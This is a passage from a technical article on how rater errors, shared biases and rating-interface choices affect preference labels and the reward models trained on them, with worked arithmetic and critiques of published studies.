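That conclusion is doubtful. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they took on, so a harsh rater would have lowered all 19 scores and left the ranking mostly unchanged. The paper also fits a separate model to each source's summaries and describes no step that gives those fits a common zero point. Without one, an estimate of 2 for one source needn't mean better summaries than an estimate of 1.5 for another. The paper calls its results a proof of concept, and it had no responses of known quality to check which ranking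 was right.

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that common Rasch models assume a rater is equally severe on every item and throughout the session, so they can't capture drift or extra harshness towards one kind of response. In the OpenAI data, the same person's estimated severity varied noticeably from one source of summaries to another. A 0-to-100 slider would also need 100 thresholds for each rater, so developers would have to group the scores into a few bands first.

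### Agreement, accuracy and taste

Kennedy and colleagues point out that raters can agree on a biased assessment. Agreement also doesn't show that a scale works as intended. When Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer the hate speech questionnaire, their answers to the question about violence agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758), but the thresholds for the question's five answers were out of order.

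Low agreement can also make useful ratings look worthless. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative teamwork, four raters scored all 148 submissions. The raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36, and alpha was close to zero because it counts such differences as disagreement. But their scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55, and all four gave higher scores to the same one of the study's two main groups. Kennedy and colleagues argue that a harsh rater and a lenient one should give the same comment different scores, and that each rater only needs to interpret the questions consistently.

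Some of the remaining disagreement may be taste. In the worked example, the rater-by-item variance of 80 persists when the same people score the same responses again, so it isn't carelessness. A developer can look for a pattern in it. If a rater scores short answers 6 points higher than other raters do in one half of the shared responses, and does the same in the other half, that rater probably likes short answers. The rater may also have understood "helpful" differently from everyone else, so the developer can ask why they scored that way.

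Whether to count taste as error depends on the purpose. If a reward model should reflect the average rater, the taste variance of 80 is noise, and using more raters will reduce it. If the goal is to predict a particular rater's next rating, severity and taste both count as signal, and a single rating has a reliability of (120 + 60 + 80)/300, or 0.87.

### Checking data that has no repeats

Many preference datasets have one label for each pair and no record of who gave it. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University (2024) proposed a way to look for doubtful labels in such data. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs, each in a different random order. For every pair, they subtracted the rejected response's reward from the chosen response's reward under each model, then averaged the ten gaps. A negative average means that the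 models, on average, gave a higher reward to the response that the rater rejected.

About 25% of the pairs in Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless responses had a negative average gap. In one, a person asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the rater chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice. The average gap for that pair was −5.86. Another pair, made up of two nearly identical questions about a running routine, had a gap of 0.0027.

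To check the method, the researchers had GPT-4 judge pairs that they had kept out of training. They sorted the pairs by average gap and divided them into groups of 500:

| Average gap | GPT-4 agreed with the human label |
|---|---|
| Highest | 95.6% |
| Near zero | 54.4% |
| Lowest | 16.4% |

The 84% mistake rate is for the lowest group, which contains only the most extreme cases, so it doesn't apply to all the negative gaps. Ordinary disagreement could produce about as many negative gaps. Anthropic's researchers and its raters agreed on only about 63% of pairs, which is about how often two people would agree if each independently took the minority view a quarter of the time. The average share of minority views would be even higher if some pairs are harder than others. So roughly a quarter of labels would go against the majority even if every rater reported a real preference.

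The researchers also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest gaps did worse than guessing on held-out pairs, and reversing the labels in those tenths made them about as useful as normal data. The researchers took this to confirm that the labels were wrong, but a minority with different tastes would produce the same result. If most raters like detail and some like brevity, a model trained only on the second group's choices will fail to predict the first group's, and reversing the labels will fix it. The Anthropic data also mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict.

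The published version, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (2024), also covers OpenAI's summary data, where about 15% of the average gaps were negative. The researchers tried several uses for the flagged labels. In the simplest, they reversed those with the lowest gaps (the bottom 10% in the Anthropic data), trained a reward model, and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model. GPT-4 compared the result with a model trained in the ordinary way, on 100 prompts for each test:

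| Test | Better | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 66 | 24 | 10 |
| Helpfulness | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 53 | 5 | 42 |
| Summaries of news articles | 53 | 12 | 35 |

Reversing labels helped a lot with harmlessness but made no difference to helpfulness. The gain on Reddit summaries could easily be due to chance. The researchers also tried replacing each label with a probability based on the average gap, which did at least as well as reversing labels on all four tests.

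They released the Anthropic data with the gaps attached, and others have since built on the idea. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) describes using a committee of reward models to flag labels that its members reject. Language models trained on the filtered data did significantly better than those trained on the original data. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of cleaning methods, treats a negative gap only as a sign of a possible mistake, which is the safer interpretation.

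The method misses errors that all the models have learned. The ten models differ only in the order in which they saw the data, so they all learn any consistent bias in it. Suppose 100 pairs each contain a long wrong answer and a short right one, and raters choose the long one in 80 of them. The models learn to score the long answers about 1.39 higher. The 80 wrong labels then have positive gaps and pass the check, while the 20 correct labels have negative gaps and are flagged. If the developer reverses the flagged labels, all 100 will be wrong.

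More reward models won't reveal the errors they share, since they would learn from the same labels. An outside judge might reveal some of them. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) had GPT-4 relabel the Anthropic data four times to find ambiguous pairs, but GPT-4 may share some of the raters' biases, including a bias toward longer responses. A more dependable check is to have several careful people judge a random sample of the pairs again, without seeing the original labels. The sample should include pairs that the models didn't flag, because the shared errors will be among them.

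## Whether reward models average out rating errors

Reward models average out errors that have nothing to do with the text of a response. In training, a reward model gets only the prompt, the responses and the ratings. If nothing in the text predicts an error, the error looks like scatter and cancels over many examples. If the error goes along with something in the text, such as length, tone or topic, the model can lower its loss by learning it. For a flexible regression model with unlimited data,

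learned reward = quality + average error on responses like this one

so more ratings remove only the part of the error that averages zero. Choices work in a similar way, except that the error changes the share of raters who pick each response.

### Random flips shrink reward gaps

Suppose A is better than B by a reward gap of 2, so raters choose A 88.1% of the time. Now swap the two responses in a random 20% of the labels. A keeps 80% of its own votes and gains 20% of B's, so its share becomes

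0.8 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.119 = 0.728

The reward model then learns a gap of ln(0.728/0.272), or 0.99, which is about half the true gap. The same calculation for other gaps gives:

| True gap | Share choosing A | Share after 20% flips | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 53.0% | 51.8% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 63.9% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 72.8% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 78.9% | 1.32 |
| Unanimous | 100% | 80% | 1.39 |

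Flipping labels at any rate below 50% preserves the order of the rewards, because the larger of two shares stays larger. But it shrinks the gaps between rewards, large gaps more than small ones, so the gaps no longer add up. If A is 2 above B and B is 2 above C, the flipped labels imply a gap of 0.99 for each pair but only 1.32 between A and C, so no set of rewards fits all three pairs exactly.

With limited data, flips can also reverse the order by chance. Suppose everyone prefers A and flips are the only error. A's lead then shrinks as the flip rate rises, and it takes more labels for the lead to reach two standard errors:

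| Flip rate | A's lead per 100 labels | Labels needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 2 |
| 20% | 60 | 7 |
| 30% | 40 | 21 |
| 40% | 20 | 96 |
| 45% | 10 | 396 |

Raising the flip rate from 10% to 20% requires about five extra labels, while raising it from 40% to 45% requires about 300. A developer with plenty of data may barely notice moderate noise but run into serious trouble as the flip rate approaches 50%.

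### More data confirms a shared bias

Now suppose two responses are equally good, but something about one of them, perhaps a reassuring tone, raises its share of the votes from 50% to 53%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use this example to show how a small bias enters the rewards. The reward model learns a gap of

ln(0.53/0.47) = 0.12

in favour of the reassuring response. With 100 labels on such pairs, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.20, so nobody could distinguish it from zero. With 10,000 labels the standard error is 0.02, and the model has good statistical grounds for a difference in quality that doesn't exist.

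Unlike random flips, a bias that raters share can reverse the order of two responses even with unlimited data. For example, if the bias favors one response by 0.12 and the other is really better by 0.05, the better response ends up 0.07 behind.

### The same rule for scores

Suppose ten raters each score 100 answers, and 100 of the 1,000 answers are about mathematics. All ten make random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, and one of them also scores everything 15 points too low. What happens next depends on who scores the mathematics:

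| Assignment | Average error on mathematics | Average error on everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Severe rater scores all the mathematics | −15 | 0 |

Both rows contain the same raters and the same number of harsh scores. In the first, harshness is unrelated to the text, so the model learns rewards that are 1.5 points too low for every answer, which does no harm. In the second, it learns to score mathematics answers 15 points too low. Random errors add an uncertainty of about 1 point to the mathematics average. Collecting ten times as many ratings would reduce that uncertainty to 0.3 points but would not reduce the 15-point error.

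How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the rewards. If all answers to a mathematics prompt lose 15 points, their ranking stays the same, but a filter that drops every answer below a fixed score would remove far too many mathematics answers. The damage is worse if the severe rater scores only the answers from one language model, because the reward model can then learn to give that model's style lower scores and misrank answers to the same prompt.

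### Experiments with added noise

Researchers have tested some of this by corrupting labels on purpose. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of pairs from four public datasets. They trained reward models on the results, using four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept most of their best accuracy:

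| Dataset | Share of best accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | 78.9% to 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 93.3% to 95.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 92.4% to 95.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 84.9% to 94.4% |

Shen and colleagues call all four datasets extremely robust to noise, but percentages of the best accuracy understate the loss because a model that guesses is right half the time. If the best accuracy were 70%, a model that guessed would still reach 71% of it. A model that reached 95% of it would be right 66.5% of the time, and one that reached 78.9% would be right only about 55% of the time.

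The Anthropic data did worst, and Shen and colleagues suspect from the models' predictions that its labels were noisier to begin with. That fits the earlier estimate that about a quarter of its labels go against the majority. Flipping 30% of all its labels would leave about 40% against the majority, a level where noise starts to become very harmful.

As expected from the arithmetic, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50% when the flip rate rose, so the reward gaps shrank. With 30% of labels flipped, an ideal fit would never give any response more than a 70% chance of winning. On UltraFeedback, the average calibration error (the difference between predicted and actual frequencies) fell from 0.183 to 0.086, because the models trained on unflipped labels had been overconfident and the noise happened to correct this.

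An experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, followed the noise through to the finished language model. It used T5 models, which are small and old by now, and DPO instead of a separate reward model. A large model trained on human preferences stood in for the truth. It labelled pairs of summaries or chat responses, and the researchers corrupted those labels in three ways:

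- They flipped a fixed share of labels at random.
- They made flips more likely when the two responses were close in quality.
- They added a random error to each response's reward before comparing the two.

They then measured how often the large model preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's (the win rate). Below a noise rate of 30%, 10 more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped a little at 45% noise but did harm at 50%. The steep fall at high noise rates is expected, given the number of labels needed at each flip rate.

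Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of noise at equal rates, and they concluded that the rate matters more than the type. This finding covers only the types they tried, none of which is a shared bias. Even their third method adds errors with the same average to both responses, so any error common to both cancels when they are compared. Keeping the trained model closer to its starting point did not limit the damage, and neither did raising dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Filtering out low-confidence labels helped with some kinds of noise.

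#### What the ordinal-regression tests measured

Afsharrad and colleagues, who proposed learned thresholds for graded preferences, also tested their method by training a Llama model on HelpSteer2 with between 25% and 100% of the grades altered. In one test they moved each altered grade by one step, and in the other they replaced it with a random grade. The last column below is a calculation from the test design, in which a random draw from seven grades reverses a real preference three times in seven.

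| Grades altered | RewardBench, moved one step | RewardBench, random grade | Preferences reversed by random grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 84.3 | 0% |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 | 11% |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 | 21% |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 | 32% |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 | 43% |

Afsharrad and colleagues call the one-step change "systematic shift noise". They say it represents annotators who consistently overestimate or underestimate how strong a preference is. They conclude that the learned thresholds absorb systematic biases.

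The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because each altered grade was equally likely to move up or down. "Slightly better" became "better" half the time and a tie the other half, so its average stayed the same. Only the most extreme grades changed on average, because they couldn't move outwards. A single step also never turns a preference for one response into a preference for the other. The test therefore shows that the method tolerates small random changes in the grades. The training curves support this reading, because as more training grades were altered, the model fitted them less well but still predicted unaltered grades about as well as before.

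The researchers could have tested a shared bias by moving every grade one step towards the longer response, which would have turned ties into slight preferences for length. The thresholds would probably not correct for this bias, because length is visible in the text and the reward model can learn to favor it.

The random grades caused larger losses, although at 25% the loss (3.9 points) only slightly exceeded the largest loss in the one-step test (3.5 points). All these results come from one model and one dataset, and differences of a few points are probably due to chance.

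### Offsets and narrow scales

The experiments so far altered choices or grades, but Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) altered absolute scores in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*. In place of human raters, they prompted a language model to play 14 characters, such as a child, a professor and a chief executive, and had the characters score 2,000 responses from 0 to 10. Ten automated judges scored the same responses for qualities such as truthfulness and clarity. The researchers then trained a small model, called an aggregator, to predict a character's score from the ten judges' scores, without access to the responses themselves.

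Before any corruption, the aggregator explained about 58% of the variation in the characters' scores (an R² of about 0.58) when it was trained on the score of one character picked at random for each response. R² rose to almost 0.70 when it was trained on the average of all 14 characters, because averaging removed some of their differences in taste.

Next they replaced a growing share of the characters with distorted versions:

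| Distortion | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Random variation of 3 points | R² above 0.50 at 30% contamination |
| Consistent offset of up to 2 points, higher or lower | R² below 0.40 at 50% contamination |
| Scores compressed from 0–10 to 2–8 | R² below 0.40 at 50% contamination, with the sharpest decline |

This agrees with the general rule that random errors do less harm than consistent ones. But R² measures whether the predictions have the right values, and a distortion can make the values wrong without changing the order of the responses. Suppose half the raters turn each score s into 2 + 0.6s. A regression model then learns the average of the two scales, 1 + 0.8s, which keeps every response in the right order. If the true scores averaged 8 with a standard deviation of 1.5, this change of scale alone would lower R² from 0.58 to about 0.40. So the result for compressed scores could be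 due entirely to predictions that were too low. Sprejer and colleagues don't report how well the aggregator ranked responses, which would matter most for a reward model.

The result for offsets is harder to explain. Offsets spread evenly between −2 and 2 have a variance of about 1.3, while random errors with a standard deviation of 3 have a variance of 9. The offsets should therefore do less damage than the random errors if they cancel out, but with only 14 characters, they may not have.

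### Keeping only the clear preferences

If noise does most harm where responses are close, a developer could discard the close pairs. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, tried this on the Anthropic data. They trained a first reward model on all the pairs, measured the size of its reward gap for each one, and kept the pairs with the largest gaps. Then they trained a new reward model on what was left and used it to train a language model. GPT-4 compared the language model's responses with the ones human raters had preferred. The table shows win rates, with the best result from several subset sizes:

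| Base model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best subset with large gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40% of pairs) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60% of pairs) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50% of pairs) |

Filtering helped all three models more than using a random subset did. With 512 test responses, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gains for Llama and Mistral are probably real. Pairs with small gaps also had more doubtful labels. When GPT-4 judged 512 training pairs, it agreed with 83% of the human labels in the fifth with the largest gaps and with fewer than half in the fifth with the smallest.

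Lin and colleagues' explanation is less convincing. If 75% of people prefer A, an ideal loss would give A's side a weight of 0.75 and B's side 0.25, but a single vote for A gives weights of 1 and 0. They call this difference a bias and prove that it is smaller when people agree more about each pair. Their proof assumes that the single vote always goes to the more popular response. But one vote in four goes to B, so the weights average 0.75 and 0.25 over many similar pairs. Single labels therefore add noise but no bias. Lin and colleagues calculate that measuring a nearly even split to within 10 percentage points would take up to 97 labels for that pair. A reward model can do without most of those labels by learning from similar pairs.

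Lin and colleagues' own results suggest that filtering may instead have helped by widening the gaps between rewards. It hardly changed how often the reward models ranked test pairs correctly, but it raised the average probability they gave to the preferred response, which means the gaps grew. Larger gaps have a stronger effect on the language model in the next stage of training, so multiplying the original rewards by a constant might have produced the same gain. The researchers didn't test this.

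Filtering by gap size can't remove a shared bias either. If the first reward model has learned to favour length, pairs that differ greatly in length will have large gaps and stay in the data. Lin and colleagues tested the reward models on questions designed to reveal sycophancy and other unwanted tendencies. The results varied considerably with subset size, but overall the filtered models showed these tendencies slightly less than the unfiltered one.

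### From skewed labels to skewed rewards

The best evidence that reward models learn a shared bias comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025). They studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they made 100 pairs of responses that differed mainly in that feature. GPT-4o rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both responses in each pair were GPT-4o rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority view with the preferences of four reward models.

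On average, the models preferred the version with the added feature in more than 60% of pairs, and they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%. People liked lists about as often as the models did, so the models' 89.5% preference for lists isn't an error in itself. The models went wrong on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with people more than half the time. Across all five features, the amount of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human preferences and at +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

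All four reward models were trained on Skywork, which combines several preference datasets. In a sample of 2,500 of its pairs, when only one response used list formatting, the labels favoured that response 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, the labels favoured it 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates correspond to score differences of 0.64 and 0.18.

Raters' preference for a feature can look much stronger in a reward model simply because of how researchers count the model's preferences. Raters who favour lists 65.5% of the time still reject them in about a third of pairs. A reward model can match that rate by scoring lists 0.64 higher, but it then ranks the list first every time two responses are otherwise equal. Some of the apparent exaggeration could therefore come from models that learned the frequencies in their training data perfectly.

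Other features of the chosen responses might still explain the skew in the labels, and a correlation can't rule that out. Bharadwaj and colleagues went further by changing the training data. They took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones. The edited pairs in effect added a shared bias against the feature, opposite to the original skew.

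The treatment reduced the average difference between the models' and people's rates of preferring the added feature from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and reduced disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, while overall scores on RewardBench barely changed. However, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had already preferred lists about as often as people did, and flattery somewhat less often, so pushing them away from both overcorrected.

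Consistent labels can therefore create a bias as easily as they can remove one. To use them to remove a bias, developers also need human judgements of each feature on its own. Otherwise they would not know that lists needed no correction.

### Could working conditions bias the labels?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters' circumstances could be a source of shared bias. They suspect that the raters who spend long periods with distressing material, under pressure and with little support, come to prefer responses that validate feelings immediately and put off practical advice. The strain could carry over from other work, such as labelling violent content, or arise while raters compare responses about self-harm or abuse.

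Let f be the share of judgements that raters make under strain, and δ the amount by which strain changes the chance of choosing the comforting response. The overall share of judgements that favour the comforting response then changes by f × δ. If raters make 20% of judgements under strain and strain adds 15 percentage points, that share rises by 3 percentage points, which gives the reward gap of 0.12 from the earlier example.

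Raters at the same contractor may also share schedules, rules and material, so their errors may be correlated. For groups of n raters with a correlation of ρ between members, the number of independent opinions falls by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)ρ

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. Correlation makes the developer's estimates less precise than the number of raters suggests, but it doesn't change the expected size of the bias, which would be 3 points even if the raters were independent.

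The reasoning is sound, but all the numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured f, δ or ρ for people who compare model responses. If only 5% of judgements came from strained raters and strain added 5 points, the share would move by a quarter of a point and the reward gap would be 0.01. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that they have no field data. The evidence they cite for psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and it doesn't show that strain changes anyone's preferences between responses.

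Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list five predictions. The most direct is that raters should favour validating responses more as their exposure to distressing content increases, but testing it requires developers' private records. Outsiders can test whether models are unusually comforting on prompts about distress and ordinary on neutral ones. That pattern would be weak evidence because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge, a company might deliberately train its model to comfort distressed users.

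A developer could get a clearer answer by giving raters the same neutral pairs and the same pairs about distress, at random either before or after a batch of disturbing material, and comparing their choices. If the choices don't differ, short-term exposure probably isn't a problem, though strain that builds up over months would need a longer study.

### How optimisation can enlarge a small bias

A reward gap of 0.12 is tiny beside the gap between a good answer and a bad one. It can still have a large effect once a developer trains a language model against the reward model. This training usually includes a penalty, of strength λ, for moving away from the starting model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the standard result for the ideal outcome, in which

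new probability of a response is proportional to starting probability × e^(reward/λ)

A bias that adds 0.12 to one response's reward therefore multiplies its odds against another response by e^(0.12/λ). Take two equally good responses that the starting model writes equally often:

| Penalty λ | Odds multiplied by | Share of the favoured response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.06 | 51.5% |
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
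| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

With the penalty weight λ at 1, the language model writes the favoured response 53% of the time, the same rate at which the raters chose it. A stronger penalty makes the bias smaller than it was in the labels. A weaker one makes it larger, and if the penalty is weak enough, a 3-percentage-point lean among raters can become the model's usual style.

Several things can prevent this. If the response favoured by the bias is clearly worse, the bias makes no practical difference. With λ at 0.1 and a true gap of 1 against that response, the odds against it fall from about 22,000 to 1 to about 6,600 to 1, so the model still almost never writes it. If every response to a prompt gets the same bonus, the bonus cancels, which is why a severe mathematics rater does no harm at this stage. If the starting model hardly ever writes in the favoured style, multiplying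 its odds by 3.3 leaves it rare. If that style usually comes with errors that the reward model penalises, training can reduce it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress that the real increase depends on how the style correlates with the reward across all the responses the model might write, so developers have to measure it.

Training also rarely reaches the ideal outcome, and pushing harder towards it can make responses worse. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite synthetic experiments in which the reward used in training kept rising after scores from a larger reward model, which served as the ground truth, had begun to fall.

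Random noise and shared bias also interact here. If 20% of the labels are random flips, a true gap of 4 shrinks to 1.32, while a bias of 0.12 shrinks only to 0.07. The language model then learns too little from large differences in quality, and the developer may respond by cutting the penalty to about a third. This restores the effect of the gap of 4, but the bias now has the effect of a gap of 0.22, nearly twice its effect with clean labels.

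## How the rating interface changes the errors

Training can turn a small bias in the labels into a consistent pattern in the language model's responses, so it helps to prevent errors while people are still rating. Developers decide whether raters see a number, where a slider starts, how many responses appear on one screen and whether raters can declare a tie. Researchers have tested several of these choices, mostly by having people rate machine translations. They usually measured how consistent the ratings were, not how accurate.

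### Hiding the number

For PRISM, the dataset in which some people gave the same greeting very different scores, Kirk and colleagues used a slider that showed no numbers. Participants typed a prompt, received up to four responses from different models, and placed each one on a line from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each position as a score from 1 to 100, which the researchers hid so that it wouldn't anchor raters or influence their scores in later conversations. Hiding the score should also reduce clustering at round numbers, because raters can't see which position corresponds to a number such as 70.

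After the first ratings, the conversation continued with the model that had scored highest, with ties broken at random. Participants therefore had a reason to put their favourite on top but little reason to score the other three accurately. In later turns, when both responses came from the chosen model, the scores differed less.

After each conversation, participants rated their favourite model on qualities such as how well it wrote. These ratings bunched towards 100 even though the interface hid the numbers. Many of those models may have deserved high ratings, since participants had just picked them as the best. Participants did use the middle of the scale for other questions. When Kirk and colleagues asked how important value alignment was, the answers averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

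Everyone in PRISM used the version without numbers, so the data can't show whether hiding them helped. In *Crowd-Sourcing of Human Judgments of Machine Translation Fluency*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues had workers judge translations on a plain line, a line with marks at 25, 50 and 75, or a marked line with a number that changed as the slider moved. They tried eight designs in all, counting other variations such as the wording of the question, and collected 91,100 judgements. But they published only results pooled across the designs, in which two scores for the same translation differed by 13.3 points on average among workers who passed a quality check. They planned to release the data, which would let others compare the types of line.

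Repeated ratings alone would not be a fair test of showing raters the number, because someone who can see it may remember giving a response 70 and enter 70 again. That would make the ratings look more reliable without making them any better.

### Where the slider starts

A slider's starting position can act as an anchor, and a rater who doesn't touch the slider may submit a score they never chose. In *Visual Decoding Operators*, Long, Chang and colleagues (2026) had people read values off charts using a slider with no starting position. A typical participant's answers had a correlation above 0.95 with the correct values. But everyone used the same slider, so the study doesn't show how a fixed starting position would have affected the answers. The result also may not carry over to ratings of model responses, which usually lack the visible right answer that a chart has.

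A fixed starting position does little harm if it pulls every score towards it by the same fraction of the distance, because the scores keep their order and standardisation removes the change. Random starting positions let a developer measure the pull, but they add noise. If scores move 12% of the way to the starting position, that noise has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points.

A slider's fixed starting position is more harmful if its pull on ratings is stronger for responses that are hard to judge, as Lee and Morewedge's anchoring experiments suggest it might be. A slider with no starting position should avoid both the bias and the added noise, but it requires an extra click, and the place where a rater first clicks may become a new anchor.

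### Lines and five-point scales

A five-point scale forces a rater who thinks a translation lies between 3 and 4 to pick one, and they may pick differently next time. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013), in *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested whether a continuous line would make ratings more consistent. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged the fluency of translations, and some translations appeared twice, at least 40 judgements apart. The researchers divided the line into five bands so that they could calculate kappa for both formats:

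| Ratings | Same worker, repeated translation | Different workers |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale, all workers | 0.505 | 0.160 |
| Line, all workers | 0.496 | 0.119 |
| Five-point scale, filtered workers | 0.517 | 0.084 |
| Line, filtered workers | 0.647 | 0.128 |
| Line, filtered workers, standardised | not reported | 0.169 |

Before filtering, the line was no more consistent than the five-point scale. The bands make the line look slightly less consistent than it is, because a change from 59 to 61 crosses a boundary and counts as a disagreement.

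Workers passed the filter if they marked down deliberately damaged translations by clearly more than their scores for exact repeats varied. Only 13.1% of those using the line passed, and they had made 23.5% of the judgements. A developer using this filter would have to collect about four times as many judgements to keep the same number after filtering.

The filter raised self-agreement on the line but hardly changed it on the five-point scale. Graham and colleagues count this in favour of the line, but part of the rise came from the filter favouring workers who gave repeated translations similar scores. Agreement between different workers, which the filter did not directly select for, rose only from 0.119 to 0.128. Even after standardisation, it was about the same as on the unfiltered five-point scale.

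Careless rating may have hidden any effect of the scale. In the team's later study, workers earned 50 cents for 100 judgements, and the fastest spent 0.22 seconds on each. WMT still made 0-to-100 scoring its official method in 2017 (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, *Error Span Annotation*, 2024). Nobody appears to have directly repeated the 2013 comparison on responses from modern language models.

### Marking errors before scoring

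An overall score can depend on whichever feature of a response stands out. Kocmi and colleagues tried to prevent this by having raters look for errors first. In their method, Error Span Annotation, raters highlight each error in a translation, label it minor or major, and note anything missing. They then score the translation from 0 to 100 with the highlighted errors still in view.

The researchers compared this with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which trained specialists also classify each error by type and a formula turns the errors into a score. Both groups judged English-to-German translations from 12 systems and a human translator, then rated the same documents again two months later.

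| Measure | Error Span Annotation | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between different groups of raters | 0.482 | 0.281 |
| Correlation with raters' own scores two months later | 0.403 | 0.189 |
| Damaged translation scored below the original | 86% | 78% |
| Damaged passage marked as an error | 56% | 76% |
| Typical time per passage | 34 s | 49 s |

Error Span Annotation was faster and more consistent than MQM, but there are two reasons to be cautious about the agreement figures. The two MQM groups used different interfaces and saw the translations in different orders, which may have lowered their agreement. The raters using Error Span Annotation also agreed more with another group than with their own earlier scores, though one would expect the opposite because a rater has the same habits and tastes each time.

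Raters often lowered a damaged translation's score without highlighting the damage, so the highlights are an incomplete record of what influenced the score. The number of errors marked also depended heavily on who was rating. One group using Error Span Annotation marked 0.45 errors per passage and the other marked 1.00.

Kocmi and colleagues couldn't rerun plain scoring, so these figures don't show whether marking errors first makes scores more consistent than scoring alone. Plain scores from an earlier WMT evaluation ranked 69 of 78 pairs of systems in the same order as an independent MQM evaluation, compared with 74 for Error Span Annotation. This is modest evidence for marking errors first, and the comparison may favour Error Span Annotation because MQM is also an error-marking method. When the researchers calculated scores from the highlighted errors instead of using the raters' own numbers,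 Error Span Annotation agreed with MQM on 70 pairs.

Marking errors must add time, although Kocmi and colleagues had no timings for scoring alone to compare against. It could also introduce a new bias in ratings of model responses. A rater can highlight a false date, but not the absence of an interesting idea in a dull poem. If raters start to give more weight to faults they can highlight, the reward model could learn to give higher scores to safe, correct and boring answers.

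### Two responses on one screen

Raters who see responses one at a time may notice an error in one and miss the same error in another, which creates a false difference between them. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) tested whether showing two translations together would help. Professional translators marked errors in translations shown one at a time and in translations shown side by side. They also compared pairs without marking errors, using a five-point scale from one being much better to the other being much better, with "about the same" in the middle. The same three people judged each translation in all three ways. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

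| Measure | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Comparison only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese–English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English–German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |

Agreement stayed far below the usual minimum of 0.67 in every setting. Showing raters both translations together more clearly improved how consistently they marked errors that appeared in both. For Chinese–English, raters marked such errors consistently 26.8% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 67.5% when they saw them together. For English–German, the figure rose from 45.1% to 78.7%.

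Consistency also improved for pairs that raters never saw together, from 26.8% to 46.9% for Chinese–English. Song and colleagues suggest that making comparisons sharpened the raters' standards. But they collected the one-at-a-time annotations in 2023 and the side-by-side annotations in 2024. By then, the raters had more experience and had already judged the same translations once, so the interface may not explain all of the gain.

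Seeing two responses together could also widen the gap between their scores, but Song and colleagues' published averages show no general sign of this. The average difference in standardised error scores across the ten pairs of systems was 0.14 in both settings. However, the researchers deliberately paired systems of similar quality, and standardising the scores could hide a general widening of the differences.

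Song and colleagues estimate that comparing two translations without marking errors costs about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time. When raters compared translations side by side, they agreed most on the shortest texts, whether or not they also marked errors. Developers may therefore gain less from side-by-side comparison when responses are long.

### Showing raters earlier annotations

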